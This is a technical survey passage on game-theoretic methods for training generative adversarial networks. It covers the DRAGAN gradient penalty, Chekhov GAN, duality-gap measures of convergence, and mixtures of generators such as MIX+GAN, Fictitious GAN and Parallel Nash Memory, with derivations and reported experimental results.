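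Researchers still use local substitutes for regret. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) studies a different form of regret whose losses are also non-convex. One of its proposals assumes an oracle that can optimise non-convex functions, which may be computationally intractable. Another replaces the regret with a convex approximation around the strategies played.

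### Mode collapse as a bad local equilibrium

Kodali and colleagues expected training, if it converged, to end near a local equilibrium. This is a pair of pure strategies (θ, φ) at which neither player can gain by moving alone by at most a small distance ε.

In a convex-concave game, every local equilibrium is a true equilibrium and all equilibria have the same payoff, but in a game between neural networks, some local equilibria may be much worse than others. "On Convergence and Stability of GANs" hypothesises that mode collapse is one of these bad equilibria.

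They supported it with the observation that when a GAN collapses, the discriminator's score often changes very steeply around some real data points. They suggested that these steep slopes lead the generator to map many different noise vectors to the same output. In one of their examples, a GAN with a single hidden layer in each network collapses severely when trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Penalising the discriminator's gradients near real digits reduces the collapse.

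This experiment shows that limiting the slopes helps, but it does not show that the collapsed networks were at an equilibrium, which would require checking that neither network could improve by a small change. The explanation by Salimans and colleagues suggests they were not, because a generator at an equilibrium would not keep moving its collapsed samples from point to point. Both accounts could be right, but about different runs.

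In later experiments, *Generative Minimization Networks* (2021) found that gradient descent-ascent can converge to undesired solutions. Directly minimising the duality gap turned these points into maxima or saddle points, which are easier for an optimiser to leave. This makes it plausible that GAN training can settle at bad points, but it does not connect those points to steep discriminator gradients.

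### The DRAGAN penalty

The DRAGAN discriminator maximises the usual payoff minus the term

λ E_{x,δ}[(‖∇ₓ D(x + δ; φ)‖ − k)²], where δ is drawn from N(0, cI).

Here x is a real sample and δ is a small random change to each of its pixels, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance c. The gradient is taken with respect to the image, not the discriminator's parameters, so it measures how fast the discriminator's score changes as the image changes. The target slope k is 1 in most of the experiments, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Kodali and colleagues recommended about 10 for both λ and c.

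DRAGAN's penalty has almost the same formula as WGAN-GP's, but WGAN-GP measures the gradient at points between real and generated samples. DRAGAN measures it only near real data, so its penalty does not depend on θ. Both players can therefore share the payoff L minus the penalty, and the game remains zero-sum if the generator uses the original loss. Kodali and colleagues also argued that WGAN-GP's penalty does not follow from the theory of the Wasserstein distance. In that theory, the optimal critic has a slope of 1 between real and generated samples paired by an optimal transport plan, but WGAN-GP pairs them at random.

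No regret bound covers DRAGAN's penalty either. The penalty resembles the regulariser in FTRL, which is a convex function of the player's parameters, added once to the sum of all past losses. DRAGAN instead adds its penalty in every round, and the penalty is not convex in φ even for a discriminator as simple as D(x) = φx. This discriminator has slope φ, so with λ = 10 and k = 1 the penalty is 10(|φ| − 1)². That is zero at φ = −1 and φ = 1 but 10 at φ = 0, so a convex-concave game may no longer be convex-concave once the penalty is added.

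An earlier version of the argument relied on the claim that a smooth function whose gradient has norm 1 on a compact set must be linear. If so, the penalty would push the discriminator towards a simpler, convex class of functions. The claim holds for functions on the whole space but not on a compact set. For example, the distance to a fixed point outside a disc has gradient norm 1 everywhere on the disc but is not linear. Kodali and colleagues only conjectured the effect on bad equilibria.

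The simple discriminator also shows that the penalty can leave a game with no pure equilibrium. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studied a GAN in which all real data sit at 0, all generated samples sit at θ, and D(x) = φx. Near its equilibrium, this game behaves like L = θφ. The generator stops changing only if φ = 0, but there the penalty pushes φ away from zero. With λ = 10 and η = 0.01, one step moves a tiny positive φ to about 0.2.

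Mescheder and colleagues concluded that neither DRAGAN nor WGAN-GP converges in this game, while a penalty that pulls the slope towards 0 instead of 1 does. According to their summary, DRAGAN converges locally when both the real and the generated data have a density, but not in general when the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, as images probably do. WGAN-GP had still worked well in practice, as they noted, so failure in this small game is weak evidence about image quality.

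### What the experiments found

Kodali and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and measured the results with the Inception score. The first test used DCGAN, which researchers had tuned for plain GAN training. WGAN and WGAN-GP take five discriminator steps per generator step, so the comparison gave plain GAN and DRAGAN either the same number of generator steps or the same number of discriminator steps. The second test used 100 random pairings of convolutional, residual and fully connected networks, many of them badly matched.

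| Method | DCGAN, equal generator steps | DCGAN, equal discriminator steps | 100 random designs, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 6.30 | 6.99 | 2.91 (1.44) |
| DRAGAN | 6.11 | 6.90 | 3.70 (1.71) |
| WGAN-GP | 5.99 | 5.99 | 3.49 (1.30) |
| WGAN | 3.25 | 3.25 | not tested |

On DCGAN, the plain GAN scored slightly higher than DRAGAN in both comparisons, so the penalty did not improve a design that already trained well. On the random designs, if we treat the runs as independent, DRAGAN's lead of 0.79 over the plain GAN is about three and a half standard errors, and its lead of 0.21 over WGAN-GP is about one. Because all the methods trained the same designs, comparing them on each design might be more precise, but this cannot be done from the published averages.

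Two of the researchers also compared score curves for another 50 random designs without knowing which method had produced which curve. They split five points per design according to stability, and DRAGAN received 157.5 points to the plain GAN's 92.5. The researchers also removed stabilising features from DCGAN in four ways, for example by replacing the generator with a fully connected network. DRAGAN trained stably in all four cases, and the plain GAN failed in all of them. On one difficult design tested with five alternative payoffs, DRAGAN was stable with four and the plain GAN with none.

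These results are good evidence that the penalty makes training more robust, but they would look the same if it worked for reasons unrelated to regret or local equilibria.

### Testing the penalties apart from their theories

In *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) tested the penalties separately from the theories that had inspired them. They added either the WGAN-GP or the DRAGAN penalty to a GAN with the non-saturating loss, for which neither penalty had been designed. If the WGAN-GP penalty helped only by making the Wasserstein distance easier to estimate, it should do little for this GAN.

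They also tested the divergence view on the parallel-lines example of Arjovsky and colleagues, in which the Jensen–Shannon divergence provides no useful gradient. The non-saturating GAN still moved its samples onto the data, which disproves the claim that such a GAN cannot learn this task. However, the fit became worse in higher dimensions when the learning rate stayed the same.

This supports Kodali and colleagues' first premise, that GAN training need not reduce a divergence at every step, but it does not confirm that low regret explains the success. A simpler explanation from Fedus and colleagues is that the non-saturating loss gives the generator a strong gradient even when the discriminator is optimal. They also found that 100 discriminator steps per generator step gave a worse fit than 1, 5 or 10. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training works best when the discriminator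 is closest to its optimum.

The experiments on real images used coloured MNIST digits, celebrity faces and CIFAR-10, with 27 combinations of learning rates and noise dimensions for each model. Both penalties made the non-saturating GAN less sensitive to these settings and raised its Inception scores on CIFAR-10, but each penalised model still suffered mode collapse on one dataset. Overall, the penalised models performed similarly to WGAN-GP while using one discriminator step per generator step, compared with five for WGAN-GP.

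That last result also weakens one of Kodali and colleagues' arguments for DRAGAN. They had said that WGAN-GP needs several discriminator steps because its penalty depends on generated samples, which keep changing. In Fedus and colleagues' tests, the same penalty worked with one step when combined with the non-saturating loss, while WGAN-GP got worse with one step. The need for extra steps therefore seems to come from the Wasserstein loss rather than the penalty.

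Fedus and colleagues found no clear winner between the two penalties. In a few settings, DRAGAN's version collapsed where the other did not. Using both at once, with a weight of 10 or 5 on each, gave no improvement, as we would expect if they do much the same thing.

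## Chekhov GAN: training against past opponents (2017 to 2021)

In June 2017, a month after Kodali and colleagues proposed DRAGAN, Grnarova and colleagues built a training method directly on the averaging theorem. Each player responds to the history of its opponent's settings instead of only the latest one. They named the method Chekhov GAN, after the playwright's rule that every element of a story must be necessary, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018. They proved convergence for a version that needs a very simple discriminator and a perfect optimiser, but not for the version they ran on deep networks.

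### A payoff that is concave on one side

The averaging theorem needs low regret from both players, and a convex-concave payoff is the usual way to guarantee it. A GAN's payoff is generally neither convex in θ nor concave in φ. Grnarova and colleagues observed that a one-layer discriminator makes it concave in φ. Such a discriminator takes a weighted sum of the pixels and passes it through the sigmoid function:

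D(x; φ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−φ·x)).

The two terms of the original GAN payoff are then averages of

log D(x; φ) = −log(1 + exp(−φ·x))
log(1 − D(G(z; θ); φ)) = −log(1 + exp(φ·G(z; θ))).

The function −log(1 + exp(s)) is concave in s, and in both lines s is linear in φ. A concave function of a linear function is concave, and so is an average of concave functions, so L is concave in φ. The generator can be a network of any depth, because for a fixed θ it only determines the points G(z; θ) at which the discriminator is evaluated. Grnarova and colleagues call a game semi-concave if its payoff is concave in φ for every θ, however the payoff depends on θ.

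Even a two-layer discriminator can lose this concavity. Suppose the discriminator has two weights, a and b, and its raw score is abx. For a real sample x = 1, the settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give log D = −0.31. Their midpoint, (0, 0), gives log ½ = −0.69, but concavity requires at least −0.31.

The one-layer restriction also makes the game too easy for the generator. At φ = 0 the discriminator outputs ½ for every image, and the slope of L in φ is half the difference between the mean real image and the mean generated image. If these means are equal, the slope is zero, and because L is concave, no other φ gives a higher L. A one-layer discriminator therefore cannot beat a generator that always outputs the average training image, even though that image is useless. The survey *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) also calls the one-layer condition a heavy restriction.

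### The update rules and the theorem

The generator plays follow-the-leader, without any penalty:

θₜ = the θ that minimises L(θ, φ₁) + … + L(θ, φₜ₋₁).

The discriminator plays FTRL, but replaces each past payoff with a linear approximation. Write hₜ for the gradient of L in φ at (θₜ, φₜ). Then

φₜ = the φ that maximises (h₁ + … + hₜ₋₁)·φ − ‖φ‖²/(2η).

The discriminator adds up all its past gradients, multiplies the sum by η and, if the result lies outside its parameter set, moves to the nearest point in the set. The step size is η = D/(G√(2T)), where, as in the regret bound for gradient steps, D is the largest distance between two points of the parameter set and G is a bound on the slope of L.

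After T rounds, the algorithm returns two mixtures. One picks a generator uniformly at random from θ₁, …, θ_T, and the other picks a discriminator from φ₁, …, φ_T in the same way. The theorem states that these mixtures form an ε-equilibrium with ε of order 1/√T, provided that the game is semi-concave, L has bounded slope and the discriminator's parameter set is convex and bounded. Adding the two regret bounds from the proof gives an explicit value:

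ε ≤ (3/√2) DG/√T + 2C/T,

where C is the largest absolute value of L. For L = θφ with both players between −1 and 1, this is about 0.043 after 10,000 rounds. The earlier bound for gradient descent-ascent gives 0.04, but it requires a payoff that is convex in θ.

The generator mixture's worst-case payoff, where lower is better, is also at most ε higher than that of the best single generator. It can be much lower, as in rock-paper-scissors.

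### Why follow-the-leader works here

In the first section, follow-the-leader failed because its opponent kept jumping between −1 and 1. A regularised discriminator cannot jump like this because its sum of gradients changes by only one gradient per round, so φ moves by at most ηG = D/√(2T). With φ between −1 and 1 and T = 10,000, that is about 0.014 per round, compared with jumps of 2.

To turn this slow movement into a regret bound, the proof starts from a standard fact about follow-the-leader. If the generator could see each loss before choosing, and so play θₜ₊₁ in round t, its regret would be at most zero. Its actual regret is therefore at most the sum of what it loses by being one round late:

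R1 ≤ Σₜ [L(θₜ, φₜ) − L(θₜ₊₁, φₜ)], with the sum over t = 1, …, T.

These differences may be large, because nothing limits how far the generator jumps from θₜ to θₜ₊₁. But the terms can be paired differently, so that each pair contains the same generator. One term is left over at each end, and together these contribute at most 2C. The rest of the sum is

Σₜ [L(θₜ₊₁, φₜ₊₁) − L(θₜ₊₁, φₜ)], with the sum over t = 1, …, T − 1.

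Each bracket is now the difference in payoff between two consecutive discriminators against the same generator, so it is at most G times the distance the discriminator moved, or DG/√(2T). Summing fewer than T such terms gives less than DG√(T/2). The discriminator's regret is at most DG√(2T), by the standard FTRL bound for concave payoffs. The generator's loss does not have to be convex, as long as the discriminator changes slowly.

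### Why a perfect optimiser is not enough in general

The theorem requires the generator's update in every round to find the global minimum of a sum of non-convex losses, one for each past discriminator. It assumes an oracle, a subroutine that solves this problem efficiently. Grnarova and colleagues therefore describe their result as a reduction from finding an equilibrium to ordinary optimisation. They hoped that progress in supervised deep learning would provide good enough optimisers.

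Such a reduction does not exist for every game. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) considered a player with N possible choices and an oracle that instantly returns the best choice against any mixture of the opponent's actions. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee low average regret in much less than √N time, and gave an algorithm that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. Without the oracle, the time needed is about N. A network with d binary weights has N = 2^d possible settings, so √N doubles with every two weights added. If the data come from a fixed distribution instead of an adversary, the same oracle allows learning in about log N time.

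Hazan and Koren proved the same limit for finding equilibria. When payoffs range from 0 to 1, no algorithm can reliably approximate the value of every N-by-N zero-sum game to within ¼ in much less than √N time, even if both players have best-response oracles.

Hazan and Koren's proof uses a hill-climbing problem. Every string of d bits has a height, there is a single peak, and any other string has a higher neighbour that differs in one bit. In the worst case, determining whether the peak's height is even or odd takes on the order of 2^(d/2) height measurements, up to a factor polynomial in d, a result that Aldous proved in 1983 and Aaronson later sharpened. Hazan and Koren built a game in which each player names a string and the higher one wins. If both players name the peak, the payoff is ¼ when its height is even and ¾ when it is odd, so anyone who knows the value of the game also knows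 the parity.

A best-response oracle gives little help in this game. A player can beat any mixture of strings that does not include the peak by playing a string one step above the highest of them, so each best response may reveal only one step of the climb. Hazan and Koren extended the bound to continuous parameters, showing that for non-convex losses with slope at most 1 on a d-dimensional cube, the time needed grows exponentially with d, even with an oracle.

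Chekhov GAN's theorem avoids this limit because the generator's losses come from a slowly changing discriminator and so are not arbitrary. The concave payoff ensures that this discriminator also has low regret. The proof no longer applies when the discriminator is deep. But the lower bound concerns worst-case games and does not show that GANs are among them.

Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan (2018) found in *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle* that a slightly stronger oracle removes the barrier. Their algorithm is a version of follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds a random perturbation to the past losses before minimising them. They proved that it needs only a polynomial number of oracle calls, even for non-convex losses. If both players achieve low regret this way, their mixtures approach an equilibrium without any concavity. However, the oracle must find global minima, which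 nobody can guarantee for a deep network.

### The version for deep networks

For deep networks, Grnarova and colleagues replaced the oracle with gradient steps and the full history with a queue of K models for each player. With step size η, the updates are

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇_θ [average of L(θₜ, φ) over the queued discriminators + (c/√t)‖θₜ‖²]
φₜ₊₁ = φₜ + η ∇_φ [average of L(θ, φₜ) over the queued generators − (c/√t)‖φₜ‖²].

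The penalty weight c was 0.1 by default. An optimiser such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, can replace plain gradient steps.

The newest place in each queue always holds the current model. Every m steps, the algorithm discards the oldest model and keeps the current one as a snapshot. At first m is the number of updates per pass through the data divided by K, so the queue covers about one pass. After each replacement, m increases by 10 by default, which spaces the snapshots further apart. Grnarova and colleagues found this more effective than constant spacing, and hypothesised that the algorithm should replace snapshots less often as the models become more powerful.

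This version departs from the theorem at almost every point.

| | Version with a proof | Version for deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | One layer | Any depth |
| Generator's update | Global minimum, no penalty | One gradient step, with a penalty |
| Discriminator's update | Exact maximum of linear approximations | One gradient step on the payoffs themselves |
| History | All past opponents | K models |
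| Source of samples | Random choice among all T generators | Newest generator only |

The last row matters most for interpreting the experiments, because the theorem covers the mixture and not the newest generator.

Training against past opponents does not alone stop the players from circling. Suppose both players on L = θφ take simultaneous gradient steps against the average of their opponent's last five settings, with η = 0.1 and no penalty. The squared distance from equilibrium then grows by about 4% per step, compared with 1% for ordinary simultaneous steps. It grows faster because the average lags behind the opponent's current position, and responding to an outdated position pushes the players away from equilibrium.

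Grnarova and colleagues give a different, more intuitive reason to expect GANs to improve. When a generator collapses, its samples move toward whatever point the current discriminator scores highest. If the generator also has to fool older discriminators, some of which already give that point a low score, it does better by spreading its samples over the data. This explanation is plausible, but it does not depend on regret or equilibrium.

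### What the experiments found

The first test used points from seven narrow Gaussian clusters arranged in a circle. An ordinary GAN covered only some of the clusters when the generator's noise had 256 dimensions, while Chekhov GAN with K = 5 covered them all. Both methods covered all seven when the noise had two dimensions, like the data.

Stacked MNIST has more modes. Each image combines three random handwritten digits, one per colour channel, which gives 1,000 possible classes. Grnarova and colleagues generated 25,600 images from each model and identified the digits with a pretrained classifier to count the modes. They also measured the reverse KL divergence between the distribution of generated classes and a uniform distribution, where lower is better. The table gives means over ten runs, with the spread after each ±.

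| Past states | Classes found (of 1,000) | Reverse KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary GAN) | 629 ± 121 | 1.96 ± 0.64 |
| 5 | 743 ± 64 | 1.40 ± 0.21 |
| 10 | 795 ± 37 | 1.24 ± 0.17 |

If the spreads are standard deviations, the gain from 0 to 10 states is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Results also varied less between runs. The best setting still missed about 205 classes on average, in a sample large enough for a perfect generator to produce each class about 26 times.

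On CIFAR-10, the researchers tested whether the generator could reproduce particular images. For each target image, they searched for the noise vector z whose generated image was closest to it and recorded the mean squared error. A generator that has dropped part of the data should have a high error on targets from that part.

| Past states | Error on training images | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|
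| 0 (ordinary GAN) | 61.13 ± 3.99 | 59.50 ± 3.65 |
| 5 | 58.84 ± 3.67 | 56.66 ± 3.60 |
| 10 | 56.99 ± 3.49 | 53.75 ± 3.47 |
| 25 | 48.42 ± 2.99 | 46.82 ± 2.96 |

Training against 25 past states reduced the error on test images by 21%, while training against 5 reduced it by 5%. The researchers also trained ordinary GANs with a weight penalty and with 25 updates per step, to separate the effect of past states from the effects of regularisation and extra computation.

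The evidence on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, is much weaker. The researchers trained an auxiliary discriminator to recognise each model's generated faces, then ran it on 50,000 test photographs and counted each one it rejected as belonging to a missing mode. With a small amount of noise added to the discriminator's input, the count was 3,004 ± 4,154 for the ordinary GAN and 1,407 ± 1,848 for Chekhov GAN with 5 states. With more noise, the counts were 2,568 ± 4,148 and 1,007 ± 1,805. The spreads are larger than the means, so a few bad runs could account for the whole difference.

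Computation grows linearly with K because each update evaluates the current network against every queued opponent. The evaluations can run in parallel, but 25 past states still require roughly 25 times the computation and a stored copy of each queued network. The paper compared Chekhov GAN only with ordinary GANs and their variants, and reported neither Inception scores nor FID. It therefore gives no reason to prefer Chekhov GAN to a gradient penalty, which required much less computation.

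### The duality gap as a measuring tool

Several of the same researchers next studied how to monitor GAN training. The losses of the two networks are poor measures of progress because each depends on an opponent that keeps changing. They used the duality gap instead, which has a fixed target of zero and doesn't require labels or a pretrained image classifier.

The estimate starts with copies of the current networks, each trained against its frozen opponent, as the first section described. *A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* adds that this requires three separate sets of data: one to train the GAN, one to train the copies and one to compute the gap. Otherwise a copy could exploit peculiarities of the images it had trained on, which would inflate the gap. The paper also uses the first half of the gap, max_φ′ L(θ, φ′), as a separate score called the minimax loss, which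 evaluates only the generator and can be computed from its samples alone.

In one comparison, the researchers trained four kinds of GAN on CIFAR-10. Two used spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weights to limit how steeply the discriminator's output can change.

| Model | FID | Estimated duality gap | Correlation between FID and gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating GAN | 28.65 | 2.36 | 0.32 |
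| With spectral normalisation | 22.25 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| With spectral normalisation and gradient penalty | 23.46 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| WGAN-GP | 72.23 | 4.53 | 0.87 |

FID and the gap rank the four models identically, although two random rankings of four models would agree one time in 24. For the plain non-saturating GAN, the gap correlated poorly with FID, but the minimax loss still had a correlation of 0.88 with FID, so the disagreement probably comes from the discriminator's half of the gap. The researchers suggested that the generator might be improving while the discriminator got worse.

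The gap is most useful for data other than photographs. FID relies on a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, and for simulated maps of matter in the universe, its correlations with three physical measures of error were 0.40, 0.21 and 0.34, compared with 0.53, 0.38 and 0.71 for the gap.

### Errors from imperfect best responses

If each trained copy comes within ε of the best possible response, the estimate is at most 2ε below the true gap, apart from sampling noise. For the original GAN payoff, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and generated data is therefore at most (estimate + 2ε)/2. With an estimate of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the divergence could be as high as 0.125. For deep networks ε is unknown, so a small estimate does not guarantee that the generator is good.

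Comparisons between models are less sensitive to this error. *A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* tests five settings on the eight-Gaussian problem. When the copies trained for 2,000 steps instead of 500, the estimates for the two collapsed models rose from 10.0 to 12.3 and from 10.8 to 13.7. The estimates for the three good models never exceeded 0.06, and the ranking of all five stayed the same. A copied generator that collapses while seeking its best response is not a problem, because a collapsed generator can be a true best response to a fixed discriminator.

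A more serious error occurs where the gradients are zero. One example is L = φ² − θ², with both players between −1 and 1 and starting at (0, 0). Each player could gain 1 by moving to either end of its range, so the true gap is 2. But both gradients are zero at the starting point, so the copies never move and the estimate is 0, as it would be at an equilibrium.

*On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, by a different group, found this kind of failure in real training. The estimated duality gap stayed near zero for some GANs that had collapsed or diverged, including diverged models trained on MNIST. The failure does not affect every collapsed model, since the earlier paper had found a clearly positive gap for a GAN that had collapsed to a single MNIST digit.

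The proposed remedy adds a little random noise to each copy's parameters before training it. In the example, moving φ from 0 to 0.01 is enough, because gradient ascent with η = 0.1 then multiplies φ by 1.2 per step and reaches the end of the range after 26 steps. In the experiments, this perturbed estimate stayed near zero for converged GANs and was positive for collapsed and diverged ones. The estimate depends on the amount of noise, because larger perturbations raise it even for a converged GAN. The group used noise about as large as the standard deviation of the network's weights.

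*On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) later described both the plain and the perturbed estimates as being of limited use for monitoring. Even with perfect best responses, there may be no pair of networks with a gap of zero, because a GAN may have no pure equilibrium.

*Generative Minimization Networks*, from the group behind Chekhov GAN, used the gap as the training objective. At each iteration, the algorithm trains a copy of each network for k = 10 steps, estimates the gap and then updates both original networks to reduce it. On L = θφ, k inner steps of size γ give an estimate of kγ(θ² + φ²), so minimising the estimate moves both players straight to (0, 0) instead of circling it.

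The accompanying theorem gives convergence at the rate 1/T for noisy gradients, faster than the usual 1/√T. It assumes a convex-concave payoff, exact best responses, and a single generator and discriminator that are in equilibrium for every individual pair of real image and noise vector. The last condition requires the generator to reproduce each real image from its matching noise vector. To approximate this, the researchers used an existing network design that learns such pairs. Deep networks still violate the convex-concave assumption, and the ten inner steps for each player mean that every update takes far more computation than ordinary gradient descent-ascent.

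## Mixtures of generators and discriminators (2017 to 2021)

The Chekhov GAN theorem applies to a mixture of all past generators, but the version for deep networks sampled from the newest one. Several other groups tried to train the mixture itself. This approach has theoretical support because mixed equilibria exist under much weaker conditions than pure ones. *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games* (Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2020) cites Glicksberg's 1952 theorem that a game has a mixed equilibrium whenever its payoff is continuous and both parameter sets are closed and bounded.

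### How mixing makes the game bilinear

Suppose one player uses generators θ₁, …, θₙ with probabilities w₁, …, wₙ, and the other uses discriminators φ₁, …, φₘ with probabilities v₁, …, vₘ. The expected payoff is

L(w, v) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ vⱼ L(θᵢ, φⱼ).

This payoff is linear in w for fixed v and linear in v for fixed w, however complicated the networks are. The game over probabilities is therefore bilinear, and the probabilities are bounded, so von Neumann's minmax theorem and the averaging theorem both apply. If the players mix over all possible parameter settings, integrals replace the sums and the payoff stays linear in each distribution. But each player must then choose a probability for every setting of a network that may have millions of weights.

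For a small example, put half of the data at x = −1 and half at x = 1. Generator A always outputs −1 and generator B always outputs 1, so each covers one mode. Give the other player two critics, one that scores −1 as 1 and 1 as 0, and one that does the reverse. The Wasserstein payoffs are:

| | Critic favouring −1 | Critic favouring 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | −½ | ½ |
| Generator B | ½ | −½ |
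| A or B with equal chance | 0 | 0 |

This game is matching pennies with payoffs of ±½. Either generator alone has a worst-case payoff of ½, while the mixture has a worst case of 0. The mixture also does better than either generator alone against an unrestricted discriminator with the original GAN payoff. The discriminator gets −0.95 against A or B alone, but only −log 4, about −1.39, against the mixture, because the mixture reproduces the data exactly.

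Averaging the parameters would fail here, as it did for the two-layer generator earlier. If a generator's only parameter is the number it outputs, the average of A and B always outputs 0, where there are no data. A single generator could still match the data by using its noise, for example outputting −1 when z is negative and 1 otherwise. Mixing several small networks can therefore substitute for a single, more capable network.

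### A few weighted copies: MIX+GAN

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, worked out how many generators a mixture needs. Let p be the number of parameters in the discriminator. They proved that a mixture of n equally likely generators and a discriminator that always outputs ½ form an ε-equilibrium, with n of order

p log(p/ε) / ε².

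The hidden constants depend on the range of the payoff and how fast the networks' outputs can change. The theorem covers the Wasserstein payoff and a version of the original payoff with a bounded logarithm.

The proof starts with an infinite mixture that draws a data point at random and then uses a generator that outputs almost exactly that point for every z. This requires the generator class to contain such a network for every point. The mixture reproduces the data, so no discriminator can do better than output ½. The proof then draws n generators at random from an optimal mixture. For one fixed discriminator, the chance that their average payoff exceeds the mixture's by more than ε/2 shrinks exponentially with nε². A finite grid can approximate all the discriminators, and the logarithm of its size is about p log(p/ε). With n of the order above, the bound holds for the entire grid.

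For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million generators, before including the constant and the logarithm, and each generator may simply have memorised an image. Arora and colleagues also showed that a discriminator with p parameters cannot distinguish the full data distribution from a sample of about p/ε² images, up to logarithmic factors. An equilibrium against a limited discriminator therefore does not prove that the generators have learned the distribution.

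Arora and colleagues also showed how to combine the mixture into one larger network. An extra random input selects one of the n generators, and a large negative signal switches off the outputs of the others. The combined network has one more layer and about p² parameters, and it forms an approximate pure equilibrium with the constant discriminator. The construction does not show whether ordinary convolutional GANs have such an equilibrium.

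Their practical method, MIX+GAN, uses as many copies of each network as fit in a graphics processor's memory, usually five or fewer. The generators minimise and the discriminators maximise the sum Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ vⱼ L(θᵢ, φⱼ) over their network parameters and weights. With five copies of each network, the sum covers 25 pairings. The generators' weights are wᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ), where the numbers aᵢ are trainable, and the discriminators' weights vⱼ have the same form. Some copies tended to collapse and lose their weight, so Arora and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the weights from becoming too unequal.

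They tested it on CIFAR-10. The models in this table all used the class labels in training.

| Model | Inception score |
|---|---|
| DCGAN | 7.16 ± 0.10 |
| DCGAN with five times the parameters | 7.34 ± 0.07 |
| MIX+DCGAN with five copies | 7.72 ± 0.09 |
| Stacked GAN | 8.59 ± 0.12 |

The enlarged DCGAN is a good control because Arora and colleagues tuned it over 27 combinations of settings. It gained 0.18, compared with 0.56 for the mixture, so extra parameters alone do not explain the remaining 0.38. Mixing improved a Wasserstein GAN without labels by less, from 3.82 to 4.04. Stacked GAN, whose generators each produce a different level of detail, beat the DCGAN mixture by 0.87. When Arora and colleagues mixed Stacked GAN's upper and lower generators separately, the scores got worse. They did not measure a duality gap, so the gains could come from combining several models rather than from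 approaching an equilibrium.

### Best responses to the past: Fictitious GAN

Proving that an equilibrium exists does not provide a way to find it. Arora and colleagues gave an example in which the real data are three equally spaced points on a circle. Their generator outputs three points, so it could match the data exactly. If its points start together and the generator and discriminator take turns playing best responses, the points stay together and jump from one data point to another forever.

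Ge, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Fictitious GAN*, replaced these responses with fictitious play, a rule that Brown proposed in 1951. Each player gives its best response to the opponent's entire history:

θₜ = the θ that minimises L(θ, φ₀) + … + L(θ, φₜ₋₁)
φₜ = the φ that maximises L(θ₀, φ) + … + L(θₜ₋₁, φ).

Both players are thus using follow-the-leader, which can have high regret against a hostile opponent. But Danskin proved in 1954 that play between two such players approaches the value of the game if the payoff is continuous and the parameter sets are compact. Ge and colleagues state the theorem without a convergence rate.

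The two-mode example shows how slow this can be. Play starts with generator A and the critic favouring −1, and an indifferent player keeps its last choice. The generator plays A for 3 rounds, B for 10, A for 18 and B for 26. At the end of these runs, A's share of all rounds so far is 100%, 23%, 68% and 37%. The share approaches one half, but the newest generator always covers only one mode.

Ge and colleagues proved that the average of the generated distributions converges to the data distribution. The payoff is linear in the generated distribution, so the best response to all past generators is the optimal discriminator for their average distribution. This discriminator's output converges to ½, so the final result needs a mixture of generators but only one discriminator. The proof does not have the one-layer restriction of the Chekhov GAN theorem, but it assumes that both networks can represent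 any function they need and find an exact best response in every round. Danskin's continuity condition also requires the discriminator's outputs to be bounded away from 0 and 1, because the logarithms in the original payoff are unbounded there.

For image data, the algorithm takes a few gradient steps per round and keeps the last five models of each player. Unlike Chekhov GAN, it adds a new model after every round, so the five models cover only a tiny part of a long run. Each player trains just one network, so the method needs less computation than MIX+GAN, although every update must evaluate the stored opponents.

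Ge and colleagues' results do not establish an improvement over a well-trained DCGAN. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, their method scored 6.63 on the Inception score without labels, 8% above DCGAN's 6.16, but the 6.16 came from an earlier publication, and their own reproduction of DCGAN scored 6.72. With labels, the score rose from 7.16 to 7.27, with a spread of 0.10 on each figure. Their test of different history lengths is somewhat better evidence for the method, because scores generally rose as they stored more models, for two different payoffs.

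### Finite games with limited best responses

In *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*, Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018) noted that computers store weights with finite precision. A network then has a finite number of settings, so the GAN is a finite game with a mixed equilibrium. They called such games generative adversarial network games (GANGs).

In a finite game with mixed strategies, every local equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. If some distant setting would do better against the opponent's mixture, a player can move a little probability to it and gain immediately. In the two-mode example, a player who always uses A can move 1% of its probability to B without passing through the poor generators between them, which a gradient step on A's parameters cannot do.

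Finding the better setting is still hard, because a generator with 92 weights of 32 bits each has 2^2944 settings. *GANGs* (2017), the first version of this work, therefore introduced a weaker goal, the resource-bounded equilibrium. Each player gets a fixed procedure for finding a response, such as a set number of gradient steps. The current mixtures are a resource-bounded equilibrium if neither player's procedure finds an improvement. If both procedures always come within ε of the best response, a resource-bounded equilibrium is also an ε-equilibrium.

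The algorithm, Parallel Nash Memory, builds up a table of payoffs:

1. Train one generator and one discriminator, and record their payoff.
2. Find the mixed equilibrium of the current table by linear programming.
3. Train a new generator against the discriminator mixture and a new discriminator against the generator mixture.
4. If the new networks beat the current mixtures, add them as a row and a column and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

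On the two-mode example, again starting with generator A and the critic favouring −1, the algorithm adds the other critic and then generator B. It then finds the equal mixture and stops, because no choice in the game improves on it. Fictitious play was still far from an equal mixture after 57 rounds.

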